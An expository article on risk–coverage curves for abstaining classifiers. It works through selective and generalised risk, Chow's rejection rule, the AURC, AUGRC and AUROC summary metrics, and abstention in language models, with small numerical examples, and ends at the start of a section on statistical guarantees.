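# Risk–coverage curves for abstaining classifiers and the data needed to establish them

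## Abstaining classifiers and the risk–coverage curve

An abstaining classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes but may give no answer when a case looks doubtful. For instance, a machine that reads handwritten digits on forms can pass a smudged digit to a clerk instead of guessing. Researchers also call it a "selective classifier" or a "classifier with a reject option". Abstention makes sense where a wrong answer does more harm than a missing one. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) lists medical diagnosis and bioinformatics as fields where such problems often arise.

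A risk–coverage curve plots how often a classifier's answers are wrong against the share of cases it answers. Someone deciding how much work to give the classifier can use the curve to compare error rates at different levels of coverage. But a curve drawn from one collection of cases describes only that collection. Estimating the curve for a hospital, an archive or next year's forms requires data representative of the cases the classifier will receive.

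### Coverage, selective risk and generalised risk

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, divide an abstaining classifier into a classifier h, a confidence score g and a threshold τ. The classifier produces an answer h(x) for every case x, and g(x) is the confidence score for that answer. The system returns the answer when g(x) ≥ τ and abstains when g(x) < τ.

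A common choice of score is the largest class probability that a neural network outputs, but the score need not be a probability, because only the order of the cases matters. If every score is positive, squaring all the scores and the threshold leaves the system answering exactly the same cases. This is why Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, find that methods that only rescale scores to match observed frequencies do little for selective performance. Better performance requires a score that orders the cases better.

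For n cases, let aᵢ be 1 if the system answers case i and 0 if it abstains. Let ℓᵢ be the loss on case i, which under right-or-wrong scoring is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Then:

coverage = Σ aᵢ / n

selective risk = Σ aᵢℓᵢ / Σ aᵢ

generalised risk = Σ aᵢℓᵢ / n

Coverage is the share of cases answered, and selective risk is the average loss among those cases. Generalised risk is the total loss from answered cases divided by the total number of cases, so it equals selective risk times coverage. Traub and colleagues describe selective risk as an estimate of a conditional probability (that an answer is wrong, given that the system gave it) and generalised risk as an estimate of a joint one (that the system answers and is wrong). If a system receives 1,000 scans, answers 500 and errs on 10 of those, its selective risk is 2% and its generalised risk is 1%. Selective risk is the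 relevant figure for a patient whose scan got an answer, while a hospital that counts undetected mistakes per scan received would use generalised risk.

These formulas describe a sample. Each has a population counterpart that uses expectations in place of averages. El-Yaniv and Wiener point out that the population values are unknown because the underlying distribution is unknown. In conformal prediction, a family of methods that output a set of possible labels, "coverage" instead means how often the set contains the true label.

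### A curve from ten cases

Suppose someone has checked a classifier's answers on ten test cases. From most to least confident, the answers are right, right, wrong, right, right, right, wrong, right, wrong, wrong. Lowering the confidence threshold past one case at a time gives ten points on the risk–coverage curve.

| Cases answered | Outcome of the last case admitted | Coverage | Selective risk | Generalised risk |
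|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | right | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | wrong | 0.3 | 1/3 ≈ 0.33 | 0.1 |
| 4 | right | 0.4 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 0.1 |
| 5 | right | 0.5 | 1/5 = 0.20 | 0.1 |
| 6 | right | 0.6 | 1/6 ≈ 0.17 | 0.1 |
| 7 | wrong | 0.7 | 2/7 ≈ 0.29 | 0.2 |
| 8 | right | 0.8 | 2/8 = 0.25 | 0.2 |
| 9 | wrong | 0.9 | 3/9 ≈ 0.33 | 0.3 |
| 10 | wrong | 1.0 | 4/10 = 0.40 | 0.4 |

The risk–coverage curve plots these points with coverage on the horizontal axis and selective risk on the vertical. Abstaining more often can raise selective risk. If the threshold is raised so that the system answers three cases instead of six, selective risk doubles from 1/6 to 1/3, because the three dropped cases were all correct and the error in third place remains. Generalised risk, by contrast, can only fall or stay level as coverage falls, since abstaining on a case never adds an error to the count.

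Some of the ten points are therefore poor choices whatever the user wants. Answering six cases beats answering three, four or five on both coverage and risk, and answering eight beats answering seven. The frontier is the set of best pairs of coverage and selective risk that this classifier and score can reach. It consists of the points at coverage 0.2 (with no errors), 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0.

The left end of the curve looks best but has the least evidence behind it. The selective risk of zero at coverage 0.2 is based on only two answers. If one of them had been wrong, the risk there would have been 1/2, whereas one more error at full coverage would raise the risk only from 0.4 to 0.5. Even random scores would put right answers in the first two places one time in three (6/10 × 5/9). Rabanser and Papernot put the sampling noise in such measurements on the order of √(log(1/δ)/n), where n is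 the size of the evaluation set and δ is the accepted chance of exceeding the bound. For selective risk at coverage c, using n understates the noise at the low end of the curve, because only about cn cases enter the average.

When cases have tied scores, the curve can depend on how the ties are broken. If the third and fourth cases had the same score, no threshold could separate them, so the system would answer both or neither and could not reach coverage 0.3. Software that sorts the cases will still print a point there, with a risk that depends on the order of the file: 1/3 if the incorrectly answered case comes first, or 0 if the correctly answered one does. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) breaks ties by the index of the case, which makes the curve reproducible but still dependent on an arbitrary order. To show only the points that a threshold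 can reach, one can plot a point only after each complete group of tied cases. Another option is to admit one of the two cases at random, which gives an average selective risk of 1/6 at coverage 0.3.

At zero coverage the selective risk is 0/0, which is undefined, so Franc and colleagues define it only for non-zero coverage. Other authors assign it a value by convention, but their conventions conflict. Rabanser and Papernot set the accuracy at zero coverage to 0, making the risk 1, while El-Yaniv and Wiener remark that a system that rejects everything trivially achieves zero risk. Wiener and El-Yaniv (2015) later call such perfection vacuous in *Agnostic Pointwise-Competitive Selective Classification*, a paper on noisy data. Starting the curve at the first answered case is safest.

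### Chow's rule and the naming of the trade-off

Abstaining classifiers grew out of machines for reading print. C. K. Chow, then at the Burroughs Corporation, treated the recognition of characters distorted by worn printing and electrical noise as a problem in statistical decision theory. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, minimised the expected loss or, alternatively, the error rate at a given rejection rate. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rejection rule and a general relation between the probabilities of error and rejection.

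Under right-or-wrong scoring, Chow's rule compares the probability of error with the loss from abstaining. Let an error have a loss of 1 and an abstention a loss of d. The expected loss from answering with the most probable class is the probability that this class is wrong, so the classifier should answer when that probability is below d and abstain when it is above d. Either choice is fine when the two are equal. If a misread digit costs a firm ten times as much as having a clerk look at the form, then d = 0.1 and the classifier should answer whenever its probability of error is below 10%. With two classes, the more probable one is wrong at most half the time, so there is never a reason to abstain when d is 1/2 or more. Work on the two-class problem therefore takes d between 0 and 1/2, as *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) sets out.

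The 1970 abstract adds that one can evaluate the error rate directly from the reject function. The reasoning is short. Write R(t) for the share of cases that the rule rejects when the cost of abstaining is t. Raising the cost from s to s + ds brings in a small batch of cases, a share −dR(s) of the total, each with a probability of error close to s. Adding up the batches gives the errors per case received:

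error rate at t = −∫₀ᵗ s dR(s)

This is the generalised risk, and the formula contains no labels. Someone with the exact class probabilities could work out the whole curve just from how many cases the system rejects at each setting.

Chow's rule is optimal only when the class probabilities are exact, and in practice they are always estimates. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, which used remote-sensing images from several sensors, reports that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors, and that separate thresholds for separate classes can do better. A measured risk–coverage curve therefore describes the performance of one imperfect score, and its risk at a given coverage may be well above the lowest that the evidence in the cases would allow.

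El-Yaniv and Wiener named the risk–coverage trade-off and asked what its limits are. On a plane with risk on one axis and coverage on the other, they called a point achievable if some learning algorithm can, with high probability, reach at least that coverage at no more than that risk. Their curve is the boundary of what learning from a given amount of data can achieve, so it differs from the curve of one trained classifier on one test set.

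Most of El-Yaniv and Wiener's results concern noise-free problems, where one of the candidate classifiers is perfect. Their strategy keeps every candidate that agrees with all the training cases and answers a new case only if all the remaining candidates agree on it. Its answers are never wrong, because the perfect classifier is always among those kept. For a finite set F of candidates and m training cases, the coverage is at least 1 − O(|F| + ln(1/δ))/m with probability 1 − δ, so abstentions become rarer as training data accumulate. This guarantee does not extend to infinite sets in general. Even for linear classifiers, which separate two classes by a flat boundary, El-Yaniv and Wiener found a distribution on which any learner that guarantees zero risk must abstain on every case. Wiener and El-Yaniv later extended the approach to noisy problems with a weaker aim, that each answer should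 match that of the best classifier in the set, which may itself be wrong.

### A price, a cap or a minimum coverage

A user of an abstaining classifier can choose among three goals. The first is to set a penalty for each abstention and minimise the total penalty for errors and abstentions. The second is to maximise coverage, the share of cases answered, while keeping selective risk at or below a cap. The third is to minimise selective risk while keeping coverage at or above a minimum.

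In the ten cases, if the penalty is 0.3 per abstention and 1 per error, answering six cases gives 1 error and 4 abstentions, for a total penalty of 2.2, and no other threshold gives a lower total. A cap of 0.2 on selective risk also leads to six answers. A minimum coverage of 0.7 leads to eight answers rather than seven, because selective risk is lower at a coverage of 0.8 than at 0.7.

Franc and colleagues credit the last two formulations to Pietraszek in 2005, though the alternative in Chow's 1957 abstract, the lowest error rate for a given rejection rate, is already close to a minimum coverage. What was missing was a general account of the best strategy for each. Franc and Prusa (2019), in *On discriminative learning of prediction uncertainty*, proved that the price and the cap lead to the same class of strategies, and the 2023 paper extended the proof to minimum coverage. Let r(x) be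 the expected loss of the answer on a case like x. In all three problems an optimal system gives the answer with the smallest expected loss and then does the following:

- it answers if r(x) is below a number α;
- it answers with some probability ν if r(x) equals α;
- it abstains if r(x) is above α.

Only α and ν depend on how the user posed the problem. If the user sets a penalty for abstaining, α equals that penalty and ν can take any value. If the user caps selective risk, α is usually higher than the cap. For example, half of all cases might have a 2% chance of error and the other half a 10% chance, with selective risk capped at 5%. Refusing every case above 5% would give a coverage of only 0.5 and a selective risk of 2%, well under the cap. The optimal system sets α at 10% and answers all the easier cases and a random 60% of the harder ones. Its coverage is 0.8 and it makes errors on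 0.01 + 0.03 = 0.04 of all cases, so its selective risk is 0.04/0.8 = 5%. A user who required coverage of at least 0.8 would get the same system.

The classifier randomises at the boundary because a whole block of cases shares one value of r(x). If r(x) is continuously distributed, the boundary has probability zero and a plain threshold is enough. Randomising can treat two equally risky patients differently, which may seem odd, and a user who objects can drop it and accept somewhat lower coverage.

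The result also holds for a fixed, imperfect classifier, with r(x) as the expected loss of that classifier's own answers. The score then only has to put cases in the same order as r(x), not equal it. Franc and colleagues call such a score a "proper uncertainty score" (an uncertainty score is high when a confidence score is low). This is the theoretical argument for building abstaining classifiers from a score and a threshold, but it assumes a known distribution and does not show whether a particular score orders cases correctly.

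### The perfect-ordering curve

One can judge an ordering by comparing it with a perfect ordering, which admits every right answer before any wrong one. The classifier is right on six of the ten cases, so under perfect ordering the selective risk is zero up to a coverage of 0.6, and then rises through 1/7, 2/8 and 3/9 to 4/10. In general, if the classifier's accuracy at full coverage is a, Rabanser and Papernot give the perfect-ordering accuracy at coverage c as 1 when c ≤ a and a/c when c > a, so the selective risk is 1 − a/c when c > a.

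The measured curve for the ten cases meets this ideal at both ends. The two agree at coverages of 0.8 and above because the two least confident answers are both wrong, as in an ideal ranking. The widest gap, 1/3, is at a coverage of 0.3, where the confident mistake is first included. The area between the two curves is one of several numbers used to summarize the quality of a score.

We should not expect any real score to close the gap, because the perfect-ordering curve sorts cases by how the answers turned out, while a score can use only the evidence available beforehand. If each of the ten cases had a 40% chance of error and nothing in the evidence distinguished them, every possible score would have an expected selective risk of 0.4 at every coverage. The perfect-ordering curve for six right answers would still be at zero up to a coverage of 0.6. Rabanser and Papernot list this irreducible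 noise as one source of the gap. The others are a classifier too limited for the task, a poor ranking, random variation in a finite sample, and a remainder that includes imperfect training and shifts in the data. More labelled cases reduce the sampling noise in the measured gap but do not improve a poor ranking.

Researchers were comparing error with rejection before the term "risk–coverage curve" came into use. In *OCR Error Rate Versus Rejection Rate for Isolated Handprint Characters*, Geist and Wilkinson (1992) analysed a test of systems for reading handwritten characters, submitted by more than 25 organisations. The digit test had 58,646 images. Most entrants supplied a confidence with each answer, and the two researchers used these to draw curves of error against rejection. With perfect rejection, every rejected case would have been an error until no errors remained. The error rate initially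 fell 53% to 74% as steeply as this for all but three of the systems whose curves they fitted. Errors also became rarer among the rejected cases as rejection continued. One of the two researchers then read 10,000 of the digits himself and marked 1.22% as ambiguous. He misread 0.35% of the rest, less than a quarter of the lowest machine error rate at the same level of rejection. This result comes from one reader on part of the test, but it suggests that much of the machines' shortfall in 1992 was due to their own limitations rather than illegible writing.

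Geist and Wilkinson also found a system whose rejection process was unusually efficient because 90% of the cases it rejected carried a deliberately wrong answer, an illegal character. The same trick works on the ten cases. If the classifier deliberately gives wrong answers to every case after the second, the ordering becomes perfect, with two right answers followed by eight wrong ones, and the gap to the perfect-ordering curve is zero at every coverage. But selective risk is higher than before at every coverage from 0.4 onwards, and at full coverage it doubles to 0.8. The perfect-ordering curve depends on the classifier's accuracy, so a bad classifier can have a small gap, and comparing two systems also requires their actual risk–coverage curves.

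### Calibration set, test set and exchangeability

Choosing a threshold from a curve and then quoting the risk at that point uses the same cases twice. In the ten-case example, a risk cap of 0.2 led to answering six cases because the curve dips to 1/6 there, and part of that dip may be luck. The risk on new cases is therefore likely to be higher than the one in the table. The usual remedy is to divide the labelled data into three separate sets: training cases to build the classifier, calibration cases to choose the threshold, and test cases to measure coverage and risk at that threshold. Separating design data from test data goes back at least to the early days of pattern recognition. *The Design and Analysis of Pattern Recognition Experiments*, published in the Bell System Technical Journal in March 1962, describes testing on a second set of patterns, with the proportions misread and rejected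 as estimates of the machine's error and rejection probabilities.

Even when the sets are kept apart, the calibration cases support conclusions about future cases only if the two are alike in some way, and the most common assumption is that they are exchangeable. Cases Z₁, …, Zₙ are exchangeable if their joint distribution stays the same under every reordering, so a case's position in the sequence carries no information. Independent draws from one fixed population are exchangeable. So are files drawn at random from a cabinet without putting them back, although those draws are not independent, since each file removed changes what is left.

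If 99 calibration cases and one new case are exchangeable and no scores are tied, the new case is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. The chance that its score is the highest is therefore exactly 1/100, whatever the distribution of scores and however bad the classifier. Many formal guarantees on risk start from this kind of reasoning, which needs no model of the data. The reasoning fails when the cases are not exchangeable, for instance when the calibration forms come from one post office and the new ones from another with different handwriting, or when the calibration set contains only cases that were easy to label.

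## What the summary numbers measure

Papers that compare many classifiers or confidence scores usually reduce each risk–coverage curve to a single number. Some of these numbers describe one point on the curve and others average over the whole curve, so two such numbers can rank the same pair of systems in opposite orders.

### Risk at fixed coverage and coverage at fixed risk

Risk at fixed coverage is the selective risk when the system answers a chosen share of cases. In the ten-case example, where the wrong answers are third, seventh, ninth and tenth in order of confidence, the risk at a coverage of 0.8 is 2/8 = 0.25. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a preprint on image classification, reports this risk at coverages of 50%, 70%, 80% and 90%, rounding the number of answered cases up to a whole number.

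Coverage at fixed risk is the largest coverage at which selective risk stays at or below a cap. With a cap of 0.2, the ten cases have a coverage at fixed risk of 0.6, but a program that lowered the threshold only until the risk first exceeded the cap would stop at a coverage of 0.2. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a preprint on identifying molecules from mass spectra, reports coverage for a range of target risks and also checks that the risk on held-out data stays within each target.

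Both numbers describe a system that someone could run. They are less useful for comparing methods in general, because users will want different coverages and a method that does well at one may do badly at another. Researchers therefore also use areas under the curve, which average over all coverages.

### Three areas and a ranking score

The area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) is the average selective risk over all coverages. If Rₖ is the selective risk when the system answers the k most confident of n cases, then:

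AURC = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) / n

For the ten cases, the risks add up to 2.219, so AURC is about 0.222. Lower is better. Random scores would give 0.4 on average, and a perfect ordering would give about 0.113.

The excess AURC (E-AURC) is the classifier's AURC minus the AURC of the perfect ordering, here 0.222 − 0.113 = 0.109. It is meant to measure only the quality of the ordering, without the effect of the classifier's accuracy.

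Traub and colleagues proposed the area under the generalised risk–coverage curve (AUGRC), which averages generalised risk instead. On the ten cases it is 0.15, which is the chance that the system answers a randomly chosen case wrongly when its threshold is set at the score of another randomly chosen case.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) for detecting errors measures only the ordering of the confidence scores. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The ten cases contain 6 × 4 = 24 such pairs, and the right answer has the higher score in 19 of them, so the AUROC is 19/24, or about 0.79. Higher is better, and random scores give 0.5 on average.

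If a is the accuracy at full coverage, Traub and colleagues show that:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

With a = 0.6, the formula gives 0.05 + 0.08 = 0.13, while the average over the ten steps is 0.15. The formula treats coverage as continuous, but the average counts each error in full at the step where it enters. The difference is (1 − a)/2n, which shrinks toward zero as the test set grows. Two scores for the same classifier share the same a, so AUGRC and AUROC always rank them in the same order. For this reason, *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a preprint on rare diseases, reports AUROC and does not count AUGRC as a separate check.

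The table compares the ten cases with three variations. Ordering B has the same number of wrong answers in different places. In system C, the classifier also gets the eighth case wrong.

| | Ranks of wrong answers | AUROC | AURC | E-AURC | AUGRC | Risk at coverage 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ten cases | 3, 7, 9, 10 | 0.79 | 0.222 | 0.109 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Ordering B | 5, 6, 8, 9 | 0.75 | 0.204 | 0.091 | 0.16 | 0.375 |
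| System C | 3, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 0.88 | 0.256 | 0.078 | 0.18 | 0.375 |
| Perfect ordering | 7, 8, 9, 10 | 1.00 | 0.113 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

### How much an error counts at each rank

An error at rank t is among the answered cases at every step from t onwards. At step k it adds 1/k to the selective risk, so its total contribution to AURC is (1/t + 1/(t+1) + … + 1/n)/n. It adds 1/n to the generalised risk at each of the same steps, so its contribution to AUGRC is (n − t + 1)/n². (The appendix of Traub and colleagues prints n − t − 1 here, apparently a slip.) With ten cases the contributions are:

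| Rank of the error | Added to AURC | Added to AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.293 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.193 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.143 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.085 | 0.06 |
| 7 | 0.048 | 0.04 |
| 9 | 0.021 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.01 |

The rows for ranks 3, 7, 9 and 10 sum to the AURC of 0.222 and the AUGRC of 0.15. The error at rank 3 accounts for 64% of the AURC and 53% of the AUGRC. Moving an error from rank 2 to rank 1 adds 0.10 to AURC but only 0.01 to AUGRC.

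Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, derived the same weights for a whole population. Let G be the share of cases whose score is no higher than that of case x. Case x is answered at every coverage c from 1 − G to 1, and its loss has a weight of 1/c at each. Integrating 1/c over that range gives a weight of −ln(1 − G), and AURC is the average loss with each case weighted in this way. The weights average 1, so AURC is the ordinary error rate with more weight on the confident cases. An error at the median has a weight of 0.69, one more confident than 99.9% of cases has a weight of 6.9, and the weight has no upper limit. In AUGRC the weight is G, so no error has more than twice the average weight.

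A test set gives only an estimate of the population AURC, and Zhou and colleagues criticise most studies for using the estimate without examining how good it is. They analyse the usual average over steps and a second estimator that replaces the sums of fractions with logarithms. The second is always a little lower, giving 0.205 instead of 0.222 on the ten cases. Both estimators are in general biased in small samples but approach the population value as the sample grows.

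### Accuracy and ranking

System C in the table is worse than the original at coverages of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, and no better at any other coverage. But its AUROC is higher (0.88 against 0.79) because the added error is near the bottom of the ranking, where errors are easy to separate from right answers. Its E-AURC also improves, from 0.109 to 0.078. Geist and Wilkinson found a stronger version of this trick, which uses deliberately wrong answers.

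*Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2019) shows that AUROC can improve when a classifier gets worse. Ding and colleagues took a trained neural network that classified 95.3% of 10,000 test photographs correctly and changed its 300 least confident right answers to wrong ones. The altered network was no more accurate than the original at any threshold, and its AURC worsened by 38%, but its AUROC rose from 93.7% to 98.1%. They conclude that AUROC and E-AURC give a fair comparison only when the underlying classifier is the same.

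AURC can also differ between classifiers whose confidence scores are equally uninformative about which answers are wrong. Random confidence scores have an expected AURC equal to the error rate, so a classifier that is wrong 20% of the time gets 0.2 and one that is wrong 40% of the time gets 0.4. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) gives the example of an ensemble, which averages several models. An ensemble is usually more accurate than a single model, so its risk–coverage curve can be lower even if it is no better at detecting its own errors. Because the paper compares nine confidence scores rather than the classifiers, it uses AUROC. None of the others consistently beat the simplest score, the network's probability for the class it predicts.

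Choosing a complete system requires a number that includes accuracy, such as AURC or AUGRC. Studies of confidence scores should keep the classifier fixed. If a method changes both the classifier and the confidence score, reporting accuracy and AUROC alongside AURC or AUGRC helps show where an improvement came from.

### The dispute over AURC

Traub and colleagues set five requirements for a number that summarises all thresholds:

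- task alignment: it should depend on both the classifier's accuracy and the ranking of its errors;
- monotonicity: improving either of these while the other stays fixed should improve the number;
- ranking interpretability: it should judge a ranking by how far it is from the best one, as AUROC does by counting pairs in the wrong order;
- score flexibility: it should work with any confidence score, including one that is not a probability;
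- error flexibility: it should work with losses other than right-or-wrong scoring.

Traub and colleagues find that AUROC does not account for accuracy and that AURC does not meet the requirements of monotonicity and ranking interpretability. Among the measures they examine, only AUGRC meets all five requirements. Ordering B shows why AURC is not monotonic. Its AURC is better than that of the original ten cases, even though its accuracy is the same and its AUROC is worse. Traub and colleagues give a more extreme example with 20 cases, in which AURC improves even though both accuracy and AUROC get worse.

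How serious this is depends on whether AUROC is the right standard for a ranking. The third requirement is modeled on AUROC, so AUGRC passes it partly by construction. A user who needs answers on only 40% of cases would rightly choose ordering B, which makes no errors at that coverage, while the original makes one error in four answers. AURC gives that region as much influence as the region between 0.7 and 1.0. Traub and colleagues object that selective risk describes only the cases the system has accepted, so averaging it over thresholds ignores the rejected cases. Their argument is convincing if the aim is to count undetected errors among all the cases received, but less so for someone who cares about the reliability of each answer given.

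Their evidence from photographs is harder to rebut. They compared two systems on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and the one with the higher accuracy and better AUROC had the worse AURC. The system with the worse AURC made 446 errors, but four very confident ones produced the first four peaks in its selective risk, up to a coverage of about 0.27. Those four photographs were highly ambiguous or incorrectly labelled. A few bad labels can therefore decide a comparison based on AURC. Zhou, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration*, a preprint that shares three authors with the paper on estimating AURC, similarly criticise AURC for putting extremely large weights on the most confident cases, whose relative order usually means little.

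Traub and colleagues also ranked 13 confidence scores on six datasets with both areas. The top three differed between the areas on five of the six datasets. The rankings were stable enough across 500 resampled versions of each test set that chance is an unlikely explanation. But the same score, or the same tied scores, ranked first under both areas on all six original test sets. A difference in ranking alone also doesn't establish which area is right.

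AURC is useful because it summarises the curve people actually look at. Ding and colleagues point out that one axis of that curve shows how much work is left for people or slower systems, which an AUROC does not show. They add that AURC extends to tasks such as outlining organs in medical scans, where the loss measures the degree of mismatch. Since AURC is a weighted average of losses, it can also serve as a training objective, and Zhou and colleagues show that it can be computed quickly with a single sort of the scores. AUGRC shares most of these advantages, and its milder weights make it the safer choice for general benchmarking, especially when nobody has checked the labels of the most confident errors.

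### Crossing curves and a fixed operating point

The curves for the original ten cases and ordering B cross. Ordering B has the lower selective risk at coverages of 0.3 and 0.4, and the original has the lower risk at 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. Curves cross whenever one score has no errors among its few most confident answers while another is better at ranking errors last.

Ding and colleagues prove that, for two systems of equal accuracy, one is at least as good everywhere on the risk–coverage curve exactly when it is at least as good everywhere on the ROC curve. So if two equally accurate systems have curves that do not cross, AURC, AUGRC and AUROC cannot rank them in opposite orders. When the curves cross, the ranking depends on how each measure weights the parts of its curve, and those weights may be unrelated to what the user needs. For example, a clinic that must answer 80% of its cases would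 have a selective risk of 0.375 with ordering B and 0.25 with the original, although ordering B has the better AURC.

Two preprints report experiments in which a summary of the whole curve and the result at a single operating point rank methods differently. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes a policy that does better at coverages of 50% to 70% but worse at 80%, the coverage of interest, so its area is good but its result there is poor. In a test on matching names in text to database entries, *One Score, Two Decisions* found that one score had the better whole curve, while another did better by 8.2 percentage points at the 10% operating point. Neither difference was statistically resolved, so the test is weak evidence about which score is better, but it shows how easily the choice of summary can change which one appears better.

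Someone with a fixed operating point should therefore ask for the coverage and selective risk at that point, and the number of answers and errors behind them. Traub and colleagues agree, and recommend the area under the curve for developing methods, not for judging a particular application. For a user who knows only a range of acceptable coverages, Traub and colleagues suggest the area over that range.

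Neither kind of number reflects how serious the errors are unless the loss does. *UtilityBench* (2026), a preprint on language models, proves that two systems with errors at the same ranks have the same AURC even if one makes much more harmful errors, and that AURC can rank two systems in the opposite order to their total harm. Albzour and Lam's preprint *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) gives an example with cervical cell images. Their ensemble of two models made 25 errors, against 31 for the better single model, and had about half the AURC. But the ensemble classed 14 abnormal cells as normal, against 10 for the single model, and in screening this is the more harmful kind of error.

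### Pooled folds and other conventions

Albzour and Lam used five-fold cross-validation, a method for small datasets. They divided 917 images into five parts, or folds, and tested on each part in turn a model trained on the others. One can then compute an AURC for each fold and average the five, or put all 917 predictions into one list and compute a single pooled AURC. The results differed:

| | Mean of five folds | Pooled |
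|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.0045 | 0.0072 |
| Ensemble | 0.0022 | 0.0020 |

The ensemble's advantage is about twofold by one method and more than threefold by the other. Pooling changes the area because it ranks scores from different models against each other. Suppose fold 1 has a right answer with a score of 0.95 and a wrong one with 0.90, and fold 2 has two right answers with scores of 0.70 and 0.60. The AURCs are 0.25 and 0, with a mean of 0.125. In the pooled list, the wrong answer comes second and the AURC is 0.27. If fold 2's scores were 0.99 and 0.98 instead, the order within each fold would be the same, but the wrong answer would come last in the pooled list and the pooled AURC would be 0.06.

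Each fold has its own trained model and its own rescaling of the scores, so a score of 0.9 may not mean the same thing in every fold. Albzour and Lam base their statistical claims on the separate folds, where the ensemble had the lower AURC all five times, though they caution that five overlapping folds are limited evidence. Their most striking figures come from pooling the folds into one ranking, in which the ensemble could answer 72.8% of cases before its first error and the single model only 18.3%. Each figure depends on where one error falls in that ranking, which no single deployed model would produce.

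Smaller differences come from how the software draws the curve. *ShiftGuard* and *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) average over the n steps, as in the formula above. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) joins the points with straight lines and measures the area below, which is 0.202 for the ten cases. Dividing by the width of the coverage range from 0.1 to 1, as Albzour and Lam do, gives 0.224. These differences are negligible with thousands of cases. Tied scores matter more if a score takes only a few values. *ShiftGuard* gives each group of tied cases the risk expected if they were ordered at random.

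### Language models that learn to abstain

All the area metrics assume a confidence score and a movable threshold. A language model meets this assumption if a separate confidence score decides whether to show its answer. If developers instead train the model to reply "I don't know", there is no external threshold to move, and a test gives one coverage and one selective risk. These define a single point on the risk–coverage plane rather than a curve, so the model has no AURC.

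*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026, preprint) shows why the usual scores cannot compare models that answer different shares of the questions. If one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another answers 80% and gets 90% of those right, the first gives fewer wrong answers per question asked (0.05% against 8%), but the second gives more right ones (72% against 4.95%). Neither figure shows which model is better at choosing when to abstain, because the second might also be right 99% of the time if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

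They therefore compare systems at matched coverage. They take the coverage c of the model trained to abstain, set the threshold of the other system so that it answers the same share of questions, and compare the selective risks. If both systems started from the same model, whose error rate was r₀, the risk splits exactly into parts:

selective risk = r₀/c − A − D(1 − c)/c

Here A is the number of wrong answers that training corrected minus the number of right answers it made wrong, divided by the number of questions answered. D is the share of abstentions in which the starting model would have been wrong. Suppose the starting model errs on 400 of 1,000 questions, and a threshold makes it abstain on 300, including 240 it would have got wrong. It then makes 160 errors in 700 answers, a risk of 22.9%. If training produces equally good abstentions but also corrects a net 35 answers, 125 errors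 remain and the risk is 17.9%, lower only because the answers are better.

Zhang and colleagues found much the same pattern in TruthRL, a method that trains a model with rewards for right answers and penalties for wrong ones. They tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions. Averaged over the nine combinations, the starting model would have been wrong in 84.3% of the cases where TruthRL abstained. The figure was only 59.5% when a threshold on a simple confidence score decided when to abstain, but 84.6% with a threshold on semantic entropy, which measures how far repeated answers differ in meaning. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers, with A averaging about 5%.

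They then trained the models only to answer accurately and added a threshold afterwards, using a small classifier that predicts correctness from the model's internal activity. At matched coverage, this method had a lower risk than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, by 1.5 percentage points on average. That average advantage came from one of the three models, where it was about 5 points. On the other two, the threshold method was 0.3 points worse. The results suggest that a simple threshold is competitive with abstention training but not clearly better. The threshold also lets users change the coverage, whereas retraining TruthRL with three different rewards for abstaining moved its coverage by less than 5 points in eight of the nine combinations.

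Matching is unnecessary when one system has both higher coverage and a lower error rate. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, also a preprint, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) kept a model's answers fixed and trained a separate selector to decide which to show. On one set of trivia questions, the selector had 30.9% coverage and a 14.5% error rate among the answers shown, compared with 20.2% and 23.0% for a simpler confidence filter. These figures combine two settings, one in which an answer was worth giving only if its chance of being right exceeded 65%, and another in which that threshold was 85%. Terven and colleagues warn against calculating a system's overall benefit from such combined figures and an average threshold. They instead calculate the benefit at each threshold and average the results. On a second set of questions, the selector again did better than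 the filter by this measure, but worse than a system that never answers.

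## From a measured curve to a guaranteed operating point

A clinic may want an abstaining classifier to be wrong in at most 1% of the answers it gives to future patients. A point on a measured curve cannot guarantee this, because its selective risk is an average over one sample and would differ in another. Statistical bounds limit how much higher the true risk could be. The methods below assume that calibration cases and future cases are exchangeable, and most also assume that they are independent draws from one population. None of the guarantees automatically holds if the population changes.

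### Luck and selection

Suppose a classifier answers 100 calibration cases at a threshold fixed beforehand and gets them all right. Its measured selective risk is zero, but a classifier with a true risk of 3% would produce the same result with probability 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 4.8%.

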